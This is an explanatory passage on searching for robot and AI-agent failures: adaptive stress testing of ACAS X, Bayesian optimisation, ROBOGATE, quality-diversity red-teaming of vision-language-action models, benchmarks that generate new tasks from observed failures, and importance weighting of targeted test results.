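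In the mug example, suppose each of five seconds has no knock (80%), a light knock (19%) or a hard knock (1%), and the robot drops the mug after one hard knock or two light ones in a row. A worst-case search might return five hard knocks, which has a probability of one in ten billion. In a given order, one hard knock and four quiet seconds have a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.01, or 0.4%, while two light knocks in a row and three quiet seconds have a probability of 0.8³ × 0.19², or 1.8%. Adaptive stress testing reports the two light knocks because that failure is more likely.

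Many simulators don't reveal their internal state or let a program set each disturbance, which is why the search on ACAS X chose random seeds instead, one for each step. It builds a tree of seed sequences:

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree.
2. At each point already in the tree, decide whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. The number of seeds may grow only slowly with the number of visits *N*, roughly as 0.5 × *N*^0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
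3. When reusing a seed, choose the one with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried.
4. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree yet, add it and finish the episode with random seeds.
5. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and keep the best sequence found so far. Replaying its seeds reproduces the failure.

The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In the other 82, either no collision was reachable or the search missed it. In 100 three-aircraft encounters it found 25, some of them caused by a real design problem. In those cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and followed the same climb instruction, so they never separated. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

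Other failures were less useful. Some required a pilot to accelerate suddenly toward another plane. The probability model made this too likely because it left out the early warnings that pilots receive, and a search for the most probable failure depends heavily on that model. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* notes that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the probability of every other path. This bound is useful if the search has found the most likely path, but thousands of less likely paths can still add up to a larger total risk than that path alone.

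A variant called differential adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and looks for failures of one that the other avoids. This is close to searching for regret, since the second system's success shows that the situation was survivable. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older system failed. Studies based on plain random simulation also found ACAS X safer.

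The choice of learning algorithm matters too. In tests on self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that reinforcement learning with neural networks was more efficient than tree search and discovered failures that were more likely to occur.

### Bayesian optimisation: when each episode is expensive

*Bayesian optimisation* uses every result so far to choose the next test. It suits real robots, where a tester may be able to afford only fifty episodes. One round goes like this:

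1. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. For any untested setting, it predicts a success rate and says how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Score the untested settings with a formula that suits the objective.
3. Run the setting with the highest score, add the result and repeat.

A common score for finding a boundary is 1.96σ − |*m* − 0.5|, where *m* is the predicted success rate and σ its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 45% ± 10% for one mug and 55% ± 20% for another. Both predictions are 5 points from the 50% boundary, but the first mug scores 0.146 and the second 0.342, so the search tests the second mug next because its prediction is less certain. A score for finding the worst case would instead favour low predicted success rates, again with a bonus for uncertainty.

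Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar results. If the robot fails only in a narrow band of handle angles, the model may smooth over those failures. The computing time for the standard calculation also grows with the cube of the number of results. Kim chose simpler bins for ROBOGATE partly because they scale more easily to eight conditions, and mentions Gaussian processes as a possible extension. Kim's comparison of sampling strategies doesn't include Bayesian optimisation, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

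### ROBOGATE: a coarse map, then a closer look

ROBOGATE's two-stage search looks for the failure boundary of a scripted pick-and-place controller. The first stage spreads 20,000 episodes evenly over the space, 10,000 on each of two robot arms. It uses *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides every condition's range into as many slices as there are episodes and uses each slice once. The second stage adds 10,000 episodes on one of the arms, a Franka Panda:

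1. Divide the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and calculate the success rate in each.
2. Keep the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%.
3. Combine the ranges that these bins span into a box, and spread the new episodes over it.
4. Put 30% of them where success seems to change fastest, which Kim took to be heavy objects with low friction.

This method's weakness is that it considers one condition at a time. In the mug table, average success by row is 87%, 57% and 17%, and by column 77%, 53% and 30%. ROBOGATE's rule would keep only friction 0.5 and weights from 0.6 to 1.0 kg. It would find the boundary at 0.7 kg but miss the other two boundary points, because a box can't match a slanting boundary. ROBOGATE itself may have had a similar problem, since only 31.1% of its second-stage episodes landed in the zone with 30–70% success, although Kim expected about 40% from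 even sampling of the box.

The extra episodes improved ROBOGATE's risk model only modestly, raising its AUC from 0.754 to 0.780. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

It is unclear whether the two-stage search beat random search with the same number of episodes. For comparison, Kim reports an AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread episodes, but reports the same figure for the first stage alone, which had only 10,000 episodes on this arm. The 0.760 for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate. The 0.780 also comes from the combined data, which includes the boundary episodes. A fair comparison would give both strategies 20,000 episodes on the Franka and score their models on the same fresh set.

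The most practical product of the search is an equation for the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of mass *m* in kilograms:

μ\*(*m*) = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

For a 0.1 kg object this gives 0.43, as Kim says. For a 1 kg object Kim's text gives 0.62, but the equation gives 0.82. Anyone using the result should recalculate it.

Kim also recommends separate operating limits, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. An object with friction 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kg meets both, but its chance of success under the fitted model is only 35%, averaged over the other conditions. Separate limits don't account for heavy objects needing more friction. A 50% success rate would also be a poor standard for a factory. Kim has not yet checked the boundary on a real arm but plans to do so with 500 trials.

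### Changing the shape of the object

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, provide better evidence on both random search and real robots. ("Red-teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail:

1. GPT-4o looks at pictures of the object with numbered points on its surface, and chooses which points to move.
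2. A program moves those points at random to make ten new shapes, bending the surface smoothly around them.
3. The robot attempts each shape in simulation. For grasping, it makes 64 attempts from varied positions.
4. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves half of the chosen points again, and repeats this for ten rounds.

This method was tested on 22 household objects with a grasping model called Contact-GraspNet. The table shows the average drop in success on the worst shape found, as a percentage of the success rate on the original object, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

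| How the program chose the points | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Both columns appear to cover the same ten rounds. The search helped, adding 11 points to the drop when GPT-4o chose where to bend the object, but random changes alone produced most of the drop. All four figures are somewhat inflated, because the worst of a hundred noisy results is partly bad luck. An unchanged object with a true success rate of 80%, tested a hundred times with 64 attempts each, would show a "worst drop" of about 16%.

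Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each changed plug and 20 for each of the other objects:

| Object | Original shape | Changed shape | Changed shape after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

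All four failures recurred, and the plug results were close to the simulated ones (25% and 45%). The last column shows that the retrained robot could insert both changed plugs, so those tests were possible and the original failures were real weaknesses. The bottle and screwdriver have no such check, so their new shapes may be hard for any robot with that gripper to hold.

Four shapes are too few to estimate how often simulated failures carry over to the real robot. Goel and colleagues also didn't print any changed shapes that the robot handled in simulation, so the trials can't show whether simulation can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

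### Quality-diversity search: a collection of different failures

The searches described so far can return the same failure many times. If glare makes the robot fail, an ordinary search may produce a hundred variations on glare and never try a heavy mug. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this with a grid called an *archive*. The tester chooses the features that divide the grid into cells, and the search keeps the most severe failure found in each cell. A moderate failure of a new kind can therefore stay in the archive beside a severe one of a familiar kind.

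The friction-and-weight table could serve as such an archive if lighting and handle angle varied too. In each of its nine cells, the search would keep the lighting and angle that caused the most failures. The simplest version works like this:

1. Run some random tests and put each in its cell.
2. Pick a test from the archive and change it slightly.
3. Run the new test and find its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, or the new test causes more failures than the one there, store the new test. Then go back to step 2.

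Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, apply the idea to VLAs. Their system, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light and several colours in LIBERO's Spatial tasks. The instruction stays the same, so if a change would make it false, for example by putting the bowl "next to the plate" far from it, a program moves objects back. They also mention an earlier system, Q-DIG, which instead searches for accurate instructions that make a VLA fail.

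Q-DEG's grid separates tests by how the policy network represents them. It reduces the network's internal activity at the start of an episode to two numbers and divides their range into 100 × 100 cells. The two numbers capture about half of the variation in that activity, so some tests that share a cell may still be quite different.

The policy attempts each environment four times. If it fails all four, Q-DEG sets the failure score to zero, which keeps the search away from impossible environments but also discards solvable ones that the policy always fails. Q-DEG chooses new environments with CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that scored well.

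The optimiser's reward is the failure rate minus a threshold that rises gradually in each cell. Suppose a cell has already received ten environments, each with a 75% failure rate. Another environment with the same failure rate in that cell gives a reward of only 0.26, while one with a 50% failure rate in an empty cell gives 0.5. The search therefore moves to other cells before it has fully explored the familiar failure.

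Zhao and colleagues gave each method 3,200 episodes, enough for 800 environments, and counted the environments that produced both successes and failures. Small random changes to the original scene, CMA-ES alone and Q-DEG each found hundreds of these environments. Q-DEG's were consistently the most visually varied, but Q-DEG found clearly more than CMA-ES for only one of the three policies, π0.5.

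With four attempts per environment, these counts include some chance failures. One policy, π0-FAST, succeeds in 96.8% of episodes on the unchanged tasks. At that rate, it would fail at least one of four attempts in about 12% of unchanged scenes, or roughly 100 out of 800.

Zhao and colleagues also set aside a fifth of each method's environments and ran the original policies on them again, which gives a better picture. These are the success rates:

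| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Found by random changes | Found by CMA-ES | Found by Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

The failures clearly recurred in simulation. Q-DEG produced the hardest environments for π0.5, the most robust of the three policies, but the easiest for π0-FAST, for which random changes produced harder ones. Quality-diversity search is therefore best justified when failures are scarce or the tester needs variety.

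The work's trials on a real arm compare policies that were trained further on the successful episodes from each search, using two tasks where the gripper had to reach the right bowl. Nobody rebuilt the failing environments to check whether the original policy also failed in them on the real arm.

### Comparing a search with random search

Random search is the natural baseline, but its results depend on the ranges it samples from. Zhao and colleagues tried both small random changes around the original scene and even sampling from the full range of every setting. With full-range sampling, π0-FAST failed almost everywhere, so the search found no environments with both successes and failures. It found an average of 29 such environments for OpenVLA-OFT and about 179 for π0.5. A more sophisticated search would look far better against full-range sampling than against small changes around the original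 scene. The tester should therefore give random search sensible ranges and as many episodes as the method it is compared with, including any used to tune that method.

Both methods should then rerun the worst cases they find. To measure how agents perform on their worst levels, Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 solvable levels, run ten episodes on each, select the worst few per cent, and report only the results of new episodes on those levels. If they reported the original episodes instead, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on every level would appear to succeed only about 58% of the time on its worst 1%.

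## Writing new tasks from diagnosed failures

A search over listed conditions can find the handle angle or friction at which the mug robot starts to fail, but it can't test whether the robot has the same trouble with a jug, or when a kettle stands in front of the mug's handle, because neither is on the list. A language model can write such tasks, but it will also write many useless ones, since most ways of making a task harder have nothing to do with the diagnosed weakness.

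### From a failure to a new task

The procedure has six steps:

1. Summarise the failures in a short brief. It should give the first step that went wrong, the cause that held up under testing, the causes that testing ruled out, and what the agent does well in similar situations.
2. Choose one weakness, preferably one that recurred in new episodes and matters where the agent will work.
3. Propose variants that each change one thing, such as the object or the obstacle. Give each variant an *easy twin*, the same scene without the difficulty under test.
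4. Verify every variant and its twin, including the success predicate, which often has to change with the task.
5. Run the agent several times on both.
6. Keep the variant if the agent fails it but passes the twin. If the agent fails both, something else is wrong, and the task belongs in a separate investigation. Keep a few variants that the agent passes too, because they show where the weakness ends.

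Suppose the planning diagnosis of the mug robot has held up in new kitchens. The brief for the generator could then look like this:

```
Failure:     12 of 20 kitchens with the handle facing the wall,
             0 of 20 with the handle facing out
First error: fingers hit the wall while reaching for the handle
Cause:       chooses the handle when its fingers have no room
Evidence:    adding "by the rim" raised success from 8 to 16 of 20
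Ruled out:   poor lighting
Can do:      grasp a mug by the rim when told to
```

In this invented example, the generator proposes six tasks. Verification removes two of them. One places a mug behind a glass panel, where no arm could reach it, and the other places a mug in a dark kitchen, which tests a cause that the brief rules out. The agent attempts the remaining four, and the generator uses the results to write two more tasks for a second round.

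| Round | New task | Success | Success on the easy twin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put away a jug with its handle against the wall | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Keep: the fault is not limited to mugs |
| 1 | Put away a mug with a kettle in front of its handle | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Keep: the fault is not limited to walls |
| 1 | Open a cupboard by the door's edge because a plant blocks the handle | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Keep as a limit: doors cause no trouble |
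| 1 | Put away a saucepan with its handle against the wall | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Set aside: the robot can't lift the saucepan at all |
| 2 | Put away a bottle that stands against the wall | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Keep as a limit: objects without handles cause no trouble |
| 2 | Put away either of two mugs, the nearer one with its handle against the wall | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Keep: the fault also affects which object the robot chooses |

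The saucepan has the lowest score in the table, so a loop that simply kept the hardest tasks would have built its second round on saucepans and moved away from the weakness under study. The easy twin prevents this but doubles the number of episodes.

After two rounds, the tester can describe the fault more precisely than any setting of the original mug task would have allowed. The robot commits to gripping the handle of anything it has to carry before checking that its fingers will fit.

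Each round also changes the test set. Lai and colleagues say such a change requires a documented snapshot, an acceptance test for the new items, a way to withdraw a faulty item, new runs of the baseline agents and a public explanation of what changed.

### EnactToM: failed tasks as examples

EnactToM, the benchmark in which language-model agents share a simulated house, is the most developed embodied example. Its generator uses existing tasks as examples, most of which three target models (GPT-5.4, Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2) have failed. Juneja and colleagues set the share of failed tasks among these examples to 0.8 for the standard split and 0.9 for the hard split, each of which has 150 tasks. As new tasks join the pool, later runs of the generator draw on harder examples.

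Seven models attempted tasks from both splits, three times each. The table gives the average success rate per run and the share of tasks that a model completed in all three runs.

| Model | Target? | Average, standard | Average, hard | Three in three, standard | Three in three, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | No | 42.5% | 4.2% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | No | 39.2% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
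| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 17.5% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | No | 12.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (some runs missing) | No | 10.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (some runs missing) | No | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (some runs missing) | Yes | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The column of zeros adds little to the averages, because a model that succeeds in 8% of runs, equally on every task, would complete a given task three times in a row in only about one of every 2,000 sets of three runs. The sample is also smaller than the full splits. The percentages fit 22 cooperative tasks and 18 with private goals, or 40 per split, and 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2%.

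GPT-5.4, one of the generator's targets, lost 81% of its average score between the standard and hard splits. Among models that weren't targets, Gemini-Flash lost 90%, Gemini-Pro 83% and o3 60%. If the generator had merely found its targets' quirks, the targets should have lost the most. DeepSeek-v3.2, another target, appears to have improved, but its low standard score is probably due to missing runs, which count as failures. It scored 0.0% on the standard split's questions about what other agents know and 36.7% on the hard split's. The main results leave out Sonnet, also a target, so only GPT-5.4 can be usefully compared with the three other models. That comparison shows no sign of narrow targeting, but one target is weak evidence.

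The targets' scores may also be low partly because of how the tasks were selected. According to the paper's appendix, the pipeline accepts a task only if the target model fails it normally and passes it with full information. A tester can therefore learn more from the drop between the two splits than from either score alone.

All four models with complete runs answered the knowledge questions better on the hard split, with Gemini-Pro rising from 27.5% to 63.3%. Juneja and colleagues present the gap between knowing and acting as their main result, but part of that gap on the hard split comes from knowledge questions that models found easier. A generator that selects for failed tasks can unintentionally change properties of a test other than its difficulty.

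It is also unclear whether the splits show the effect of repeating the loop over time. Juneja and colleagues say that the splits differ only in the share of failed examples, which makes them two settings of one generator. Yet going from eight failed examples in ten to nine in ten seems too small a change to cut Gemini-Pro's success from 39% to 7%. If the hard split came later, its examples also came from a harder pool, and repeating the cycle caused part of the drop. The published comparison can't separate these explanations. The agents also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show whether the generator could keep up with agents that improve.

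In another test, the team removed the examples altogether. The acceptance rate fell to about 50%, and the accepted tasks involved shallower reasoning about what others know. Examples therefore help, but the test removed examples of both passed and failed tasks, so it doesn't show that the failures in particular helped.

### Does an explanation of the failure help?

EnactToM's generator gets tasks that models failed, but no diagnosis of why they failed. People identified the five coordination breakdowns separately, by reading the episodes. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does give its generator a diagnosis, but it tests software agents that solve cybersecurity puzzles. Each puzzle has subtasks, so the score shows how far an agent got. Several language models read the agents' logs, and another condenses their comments into a brief on where agents got stuck, which approaches worked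 and which mistakes recurred. The generator writes the next puzzles from this brief, and human reviewers decide which ones to keep.

In one case, an agent spread its preparation over several runs of a program, although each run reset the program's state. The new puzzle required the agent to do all the preparation in a single request.

To measure the effect of a brief, the team had the same three generator models write 18 puzzles without one and 18 with one. Eight agents attempted every puzzle three times. Their mean score fell from 4.07 out of 10 on the puzzles written without a brief to 3.59 on those written with one. The number of agent-puzzle pairs in which the agent succeeded on all three attempts fell from 15 of 144 to 9 of 144.

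All eight agents scored lower on the second set, but their agreement isn't strong confirmation, because they all attempted the same 18 puzzles and a few hard ones would lower every score. The result is more convincing because Guo and colleagues picked these three generators for having produced the hardest puzzles in the first set, and the next set would normally look easier after such a selection. The brief probably did make the puzzles somewhat harder, but we can't tell from the scores whether agents failed them for the diagnosed reasons.

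Evidence from driving concerns training instead of testing. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Failures to Fixes*, describe SERA, which uses a small language model to read a driving system's logs and list its failure patterns. It doesn't write new scenarios. It picks them from a bank of 1,000 recorded clips, by scoring each clip *s* against the set of failure patterns *P*:

*r*(*s*, *P*) = (1/|*P*|) Σₚ φ(*T*ₛ, *p*)

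Here *T*ₛ is a text description of the clip and φ is its similarity to one pattern *p*. Averaging the similarities can rank a clip that loosely matches every pattern above one that closely matches a single pattern. If a car brakes late at junctions and merges badly in rain, a clip with a similarity of 0.6 to each pattern scores 0.6, while one with 0.9 for late braking and 0.1 for bad merging scores only 0.5. SERA then has the language model review the selection, replace redundant clips and add clips for failures that the selection misses. The driving system trains on the result.

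| Driving system | No extra training | Random clips | Clips chosen by the formula | Formula and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.12% | 6.85% | 7.52% | 9.58% |
| VAD | 8.51% | 7.10% | 7.90% | 9.89% |
| TCP | 22.34% | 20.00% | 21.20% | 23.92% |

The figures are success rates on 220 simulated routes. All three systems did worse after extra training on clips chosen by the formula alone than with no extra training. Only the reviewed selection improved on the starting point, and the gain of about three routes could easily be chance. The columns rank in the same order for all three systems, which is a better reason to think that targeting helped.

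SERA needs an initial test to find failures, but Xia and colleagues mention no routes for that test besides the 220 used for the final scores. If they used the same routes for both, some of the gain may come from adapting to those routes.

One advantage of choosing from a bank over writing new tasks is that every clip already runs in the simulator. But the system can train only on situations that are in the bank. If no clip shows a cyclist at night in fog, the system will never train on one, even if that weakness is clear from its logs.

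### Several agents instead of one

Tests written from a single agent's failures are suitable for repairing that agent, but not for comparing several agents in a benchmark.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents CUA-SEE, a loop that rewrites test tasks for software agents that operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. It starts from 100 tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark, and rewrites them over four rounds. The system compares attempts at each task by three agents from different companies and sorts the task into one of six groups: easy for all, mostly mastered, discriminating (some agents pass and others fail), hard for all, unstable, or confounded by other problems. The group determines how strongly the generator may change the task, so one agent's mistake can't determine how the task changes for all three. The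 system doesn't count set-up faults as failures, and it marks runs that hit the step limit as incomplete evidence.

A new task has to keep the core demand of its parent and add a requirement that a program can check separately. To update the scoring script, the system keeps, modifies or removes each old check and adds checks for new requirements. One language model then builds a finished state without seeing the script, to test whether the script accepts a correct solution. Generators of embodied tasks need a similar step, as the contradictory stove task in LIBERO-PRO showed.

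The new scripts' results matched people's judgements on 84% of 400 attempts, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds. They differed on about one attempt in six, which is a lot for a loop that uses those results to choose its next tests.

Two other agents attempted the tasks in every round, but their results did not influence the tasks. If the tasks exploited quirks of the three agents whose results shaped them, the other two agents' performance should have dropped less.

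| Agent | Drives the loop? | Score, round 1 | Score, round 4 | Tasks fully completed, round 1 | Tasks fully completed, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Yes | 64.8 | 53.6 | 41% | 19% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | Yes | 61.7 | 44.6 | 34% | 13% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Yes | 61.2 | 49.3 | 38% | 16% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | No | 59.5 | 46.1 | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.0 | 44.0 | 31% | 18% |

The driving agents lost 13.4 points on average and the other two lost 12.7, so the added difficulty carried over almost entirely to the other two. Full completions fell a little more for the driving agents (by 21 to 22 points, compared with 19 and 13 for the others), but with 100 tasks per round, that difference could be due to chance.

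Wang and colleagues report larger drops for the two outside agents, 26.9 and 24.0 points, but they measure from the original OSWorld tasks. Round 1 is the fairer baseline because the original tasks used different scoring scripts and gave no partial credit, so the larger drops reflect the change in scoring as well as the harder tasks.

The tasks may be harder partly because they take more steps. The average attempt grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps, with a limit of 50. By round 4, Qwen-3.7-Plus was averaging 47.1 steps, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. The generator rejects tasks that should need more than 85% of the limit, but an agent that makes a few detours can still run out of steps. Embodied tests have the same problem, and rerunning some failures with a higher limit would show how much it matters.

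CUA-SEE also runs a separate search for each driving agent. It raises one task demand, such as the required precision, after a clear success and lowers that demand after a clear failure. This applies the previous section's boundary search to written tasks. Searching separately for each agent keeps the study of individual quirks out of the shared benchmark.

### Rearranging a room after watching the robot

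For a physical scene, the generator has to turn a diagnosis into coordinates. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, try this with a simulated robot that has to find objects in a flat. The cycle is

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*e*ₜ, *F*(τₜ))

where *e*ₜ is the current flat and τₜ the robot's path through it, drawn on a floor plan. *F* is a language model that looks at the drawing and reports whether the robot succeeded, what looked risky and what kind of change would test it. *G* is a language model that makes the change, one object at a time.

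*F* also comments on successes. It might note that a robot reached the fridge but nearly scraped the sofa, which a plain record of success would omit. The generator *G* might then use this detail to narrow the passage beside the sofa. If *G* proposes moving a chair to a spot beyond the bed, a program slides the chair in a straight line and stops it just before it hits the bed.

Stopping early keeps the scene physically possible, but the chair may no longer narrow anything, which was the purpose of the edit. Language models also misjudge distances. The team therefore tried showing *G* a picture of the flat after each edit, asking whether the edit had its intended effect and letting it try again.

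Yeo and colleagues want the generator *G* to produce flats that improve the robot's performance elsewhere, but their formula picks the flat with the lowest reward among those where the task is solvable. Like any search for the worst case, this relies on the solvability check. The only check they describe in detail is for collisions, and a flat would pass it even if furniture sealed off the fridge.

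The work is a proof of concept. It shows an example of a rearranged flat with narrower passages, and leaves retraining and comparison with random changes to future work.

### How far the loop has been closed for embodied agents

Lai and colleagues, who surveyed work up to 12 May 2026, knew of no embodied benchmark that proposes new tests in response to how current models perform, retires the solved ones and adds cases that expose the remaining failures. Their clearest precedent was Dynabench, from language processing.

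Four systems come close enough to test that statement. Two are EnactToM and the flat generator. The third, TEA, makes tasks from what an agent encounters as it moves through a home. The fourth, *Embodied Arena* (2025), is a platform that ranks more than 30 models on 22 existing benchmarks of question answering, navigation and planning. The paper describes a mechanism that regularly analyses the models' weaknesses and generates new data to target them, with increasingly complex scenes, instructions and tasks. People inspect samples and remove cases that a person couldn't make out, such as an object with only a corner showing. The paper doesn't report scores from before and after such an update.

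| Step | TEA | Embodied Arena | Flat generator | EnactToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent and record the result | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Explain the failures | Absent | Described | Shown in an example | Done by people, outside the loop |
| Write new tasks aimed at failures | Absent: new tasks follow the agent's movements | Described | Shown in an example | Demonstrated, from failed tasks |
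| Verify the new tasks | Automatic filter, people check a sample | Automatic filter, people check a sample | Collisions only | Demonstrated |
| Score agents on the new tasks | Demonstrated | Described | No scores | Demonstrated |
| Retire solved tasks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent: old tasks stay for comparison |
| Show the effect of repeated rounds | Two cycles, with more varied tasks in the second | No scores | No scores | Two splits, the second harder for most models |

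EnactToM, which appeared in the month the survey's coverage ended, is a partial counterexample. A program wrote new tasks from ones that models had failed, other programs verified them, and models did worse on the new tasks. EnactToM doesn't fully meet the survey's definition because it keeps solved tasks in the pool, though this is sensible because it allows comparison with older results. More importantly, its two splits don't establish a sequence of rounds. Its agents also act through commands such as "open the fridge", so the loop hasn't been tested on failed grasps.

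For robot arms, the automatic searches in the previous section run a complete cycle, using each result to help choose the next test, but they stay within conditions that someone listed in advance. Eurekaverse, an earlier training system that Yeo and colleagues describe, goes further in one respect, because a language model writes new obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. The courses and the robot's policy develop together, but the courses are meant to improve the robot, not to measure it.

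None of these embodied systems has therefore shown the whole procedure from the mug example: diagnose a physical failure, write a new kind of task from it, verify the task, run it and repeat. CUA-SEE has demonstrated something close to this for desktop software, where a program can read a document's exact state and resetting takes almost no effort. A robot version would need a success predicate for every new task, and CUA-SEE's disputed results suggest that writing those predicates will be at least as hard as writing the tasks.

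## Turning results from targeted tests into scores

Once a loop has written, checked and run its tests, it has a success rate, and people will want to quote it. ROBOGATE, the simulated pick-and-place test, shows how much that number can depend on the test generator. Kim ran one scripted controller on one model of robot arm, the Franka Panda, in two batches:

| Tests | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
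| Spread evenly over all conditions | 10,000 | 33.3% |
| Concentrated near the failure boundary | 10,000 | 63.9% |
| Both batches pooled | 20,000 | 48.6% |

The arm didn't change between the batches. The second batch was easier because most of the first was far beyond the arm's ability, so the search for the 50% line moved toward easier conditions. With a stronger robot, the search would have moved toward harder ones. The pooled figure also depends on the batch sizes. With half as many boundary tests, it would have been 43.5%.

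Spreading the tests evenly doesn't give a neutral score either. Kim drew friction evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1.2, which puts half of the tests below about 0.24. A warehouse that handles mostly cardboard boxes would need a different mix. Another arm, the UR5e, succeeded in 74.3% of its evenly spread tests, but Kim didn't vary friction, size, shape or balance for that arm, so the two arms' scores come from different tests.

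### Weighting results back to ordinary use

If the tester knows how the loop chose its tests, a correction called *importance weighting* can recover the failure rate in ordinary use:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tests, and *x*ᵢ is the set of conditions in test *i*. The result *f* is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it succeeded. The probability *p* is how often those conditions occur in use (the deployment distribution), and *q* is how often the loop picks them. A test whose conditions the loop picks 16 times as often as they occur in use therefore counts one-sixteenth as much.

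Suppose retraining has cut the mug robot's failure rate with the handle facing the wall from 60% to 40%, while the rate otherwise is still 2%. With handles facing the wall in 5% of real kitchens, as before, its true failure rate is now 3.9%. The loop runs 1,000 tests and puts 800 of them on the hard condition:

| | Handle facing the wall | Handle facing out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real kitchens, *p* | 5% | 95% | 100% |
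| Share of tests, *q* | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Failures | 320 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 324 of 1,000 (32.4%) |
| Weight, *p*/*q* | 0.0625 | 4.75 | |
| Weighted failures | 20 | 19 | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |

The correction only works under certain conditions:

- **The loop can pick every condition in which the agent might fail.** If *q* is zero somewhere, no weight can make up for the missing tests. ROBOGATE's boundary batch always includes at least one obstacle, so its results alone can't yield the success rate for the full range of scenes, some of which have none.
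- **The tester knows *q*.** The software has to record the probability of each test when it draws the test. A search that always runs the single most promising setting has no usable *q*, and neither does a language model that writes whatever task it thinks of.
- **The tester knows *p*.** If handles really face the wall in 10% of kitchens, the true failure rate is 5.8%, and more tests won't reveal the mistake.
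- **The agent and the scoring stay the same** throughout the batch.

The usual way to meet the first condition is to draw a fixed share of tests at random from the deployment distribution. If that share is 10%, *q* is never less than a tenth of *p*, so no test can have a weight above 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a guaranteed upper bound on a failure probability from weighted results, and the bound is tighter when the largest possible weight is smaller.

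Sometimes the tester knows only the relative sizes of the probabilities and has to divide the weights by their total. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that an estimate can be wrong on average at a given number of tests (*biased*) and still approach the truth as tests accumulate (*consistent*). Estimates that use these scaled weights are generally both.

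For tasks that a language model has written, the tester can sort situations into groups and weight each group by its share of ordinary use. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) did this for a software agent that answers business questions. It examined 107 of the agent's 4,393 sessions, deliberately oversampling hard ones, and then weighted each group by its true size. But those sessions had really happened, whereas an adaptive loop searches for failures. Suppose one group is kitchens where a handle faces the wall. A loop that searches for the worst of these kitchens will overstate the group's failure rate, and weighting the group doesn't correct this. The tests used for the estimate have to be a random sample of their group.

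### Why aiming at weaknesses can make the average less precise

The weighted estimate of 3.9% is correct on average, but its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is 0.94 percentage points. A thousand tests drawn at random from real kitchens would have a standard error of 0.61 points. The 1,000 targeted tests therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 420 random ones would.

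The table shows that nearly half of the estimate comes from four failures in easy kitchens, each with a weight of 4.75. If there had by chance been six such failures, the estimate would have been 4.85%. The loop measured the hard condition very precisely, but that condition makes up only 5% of use.

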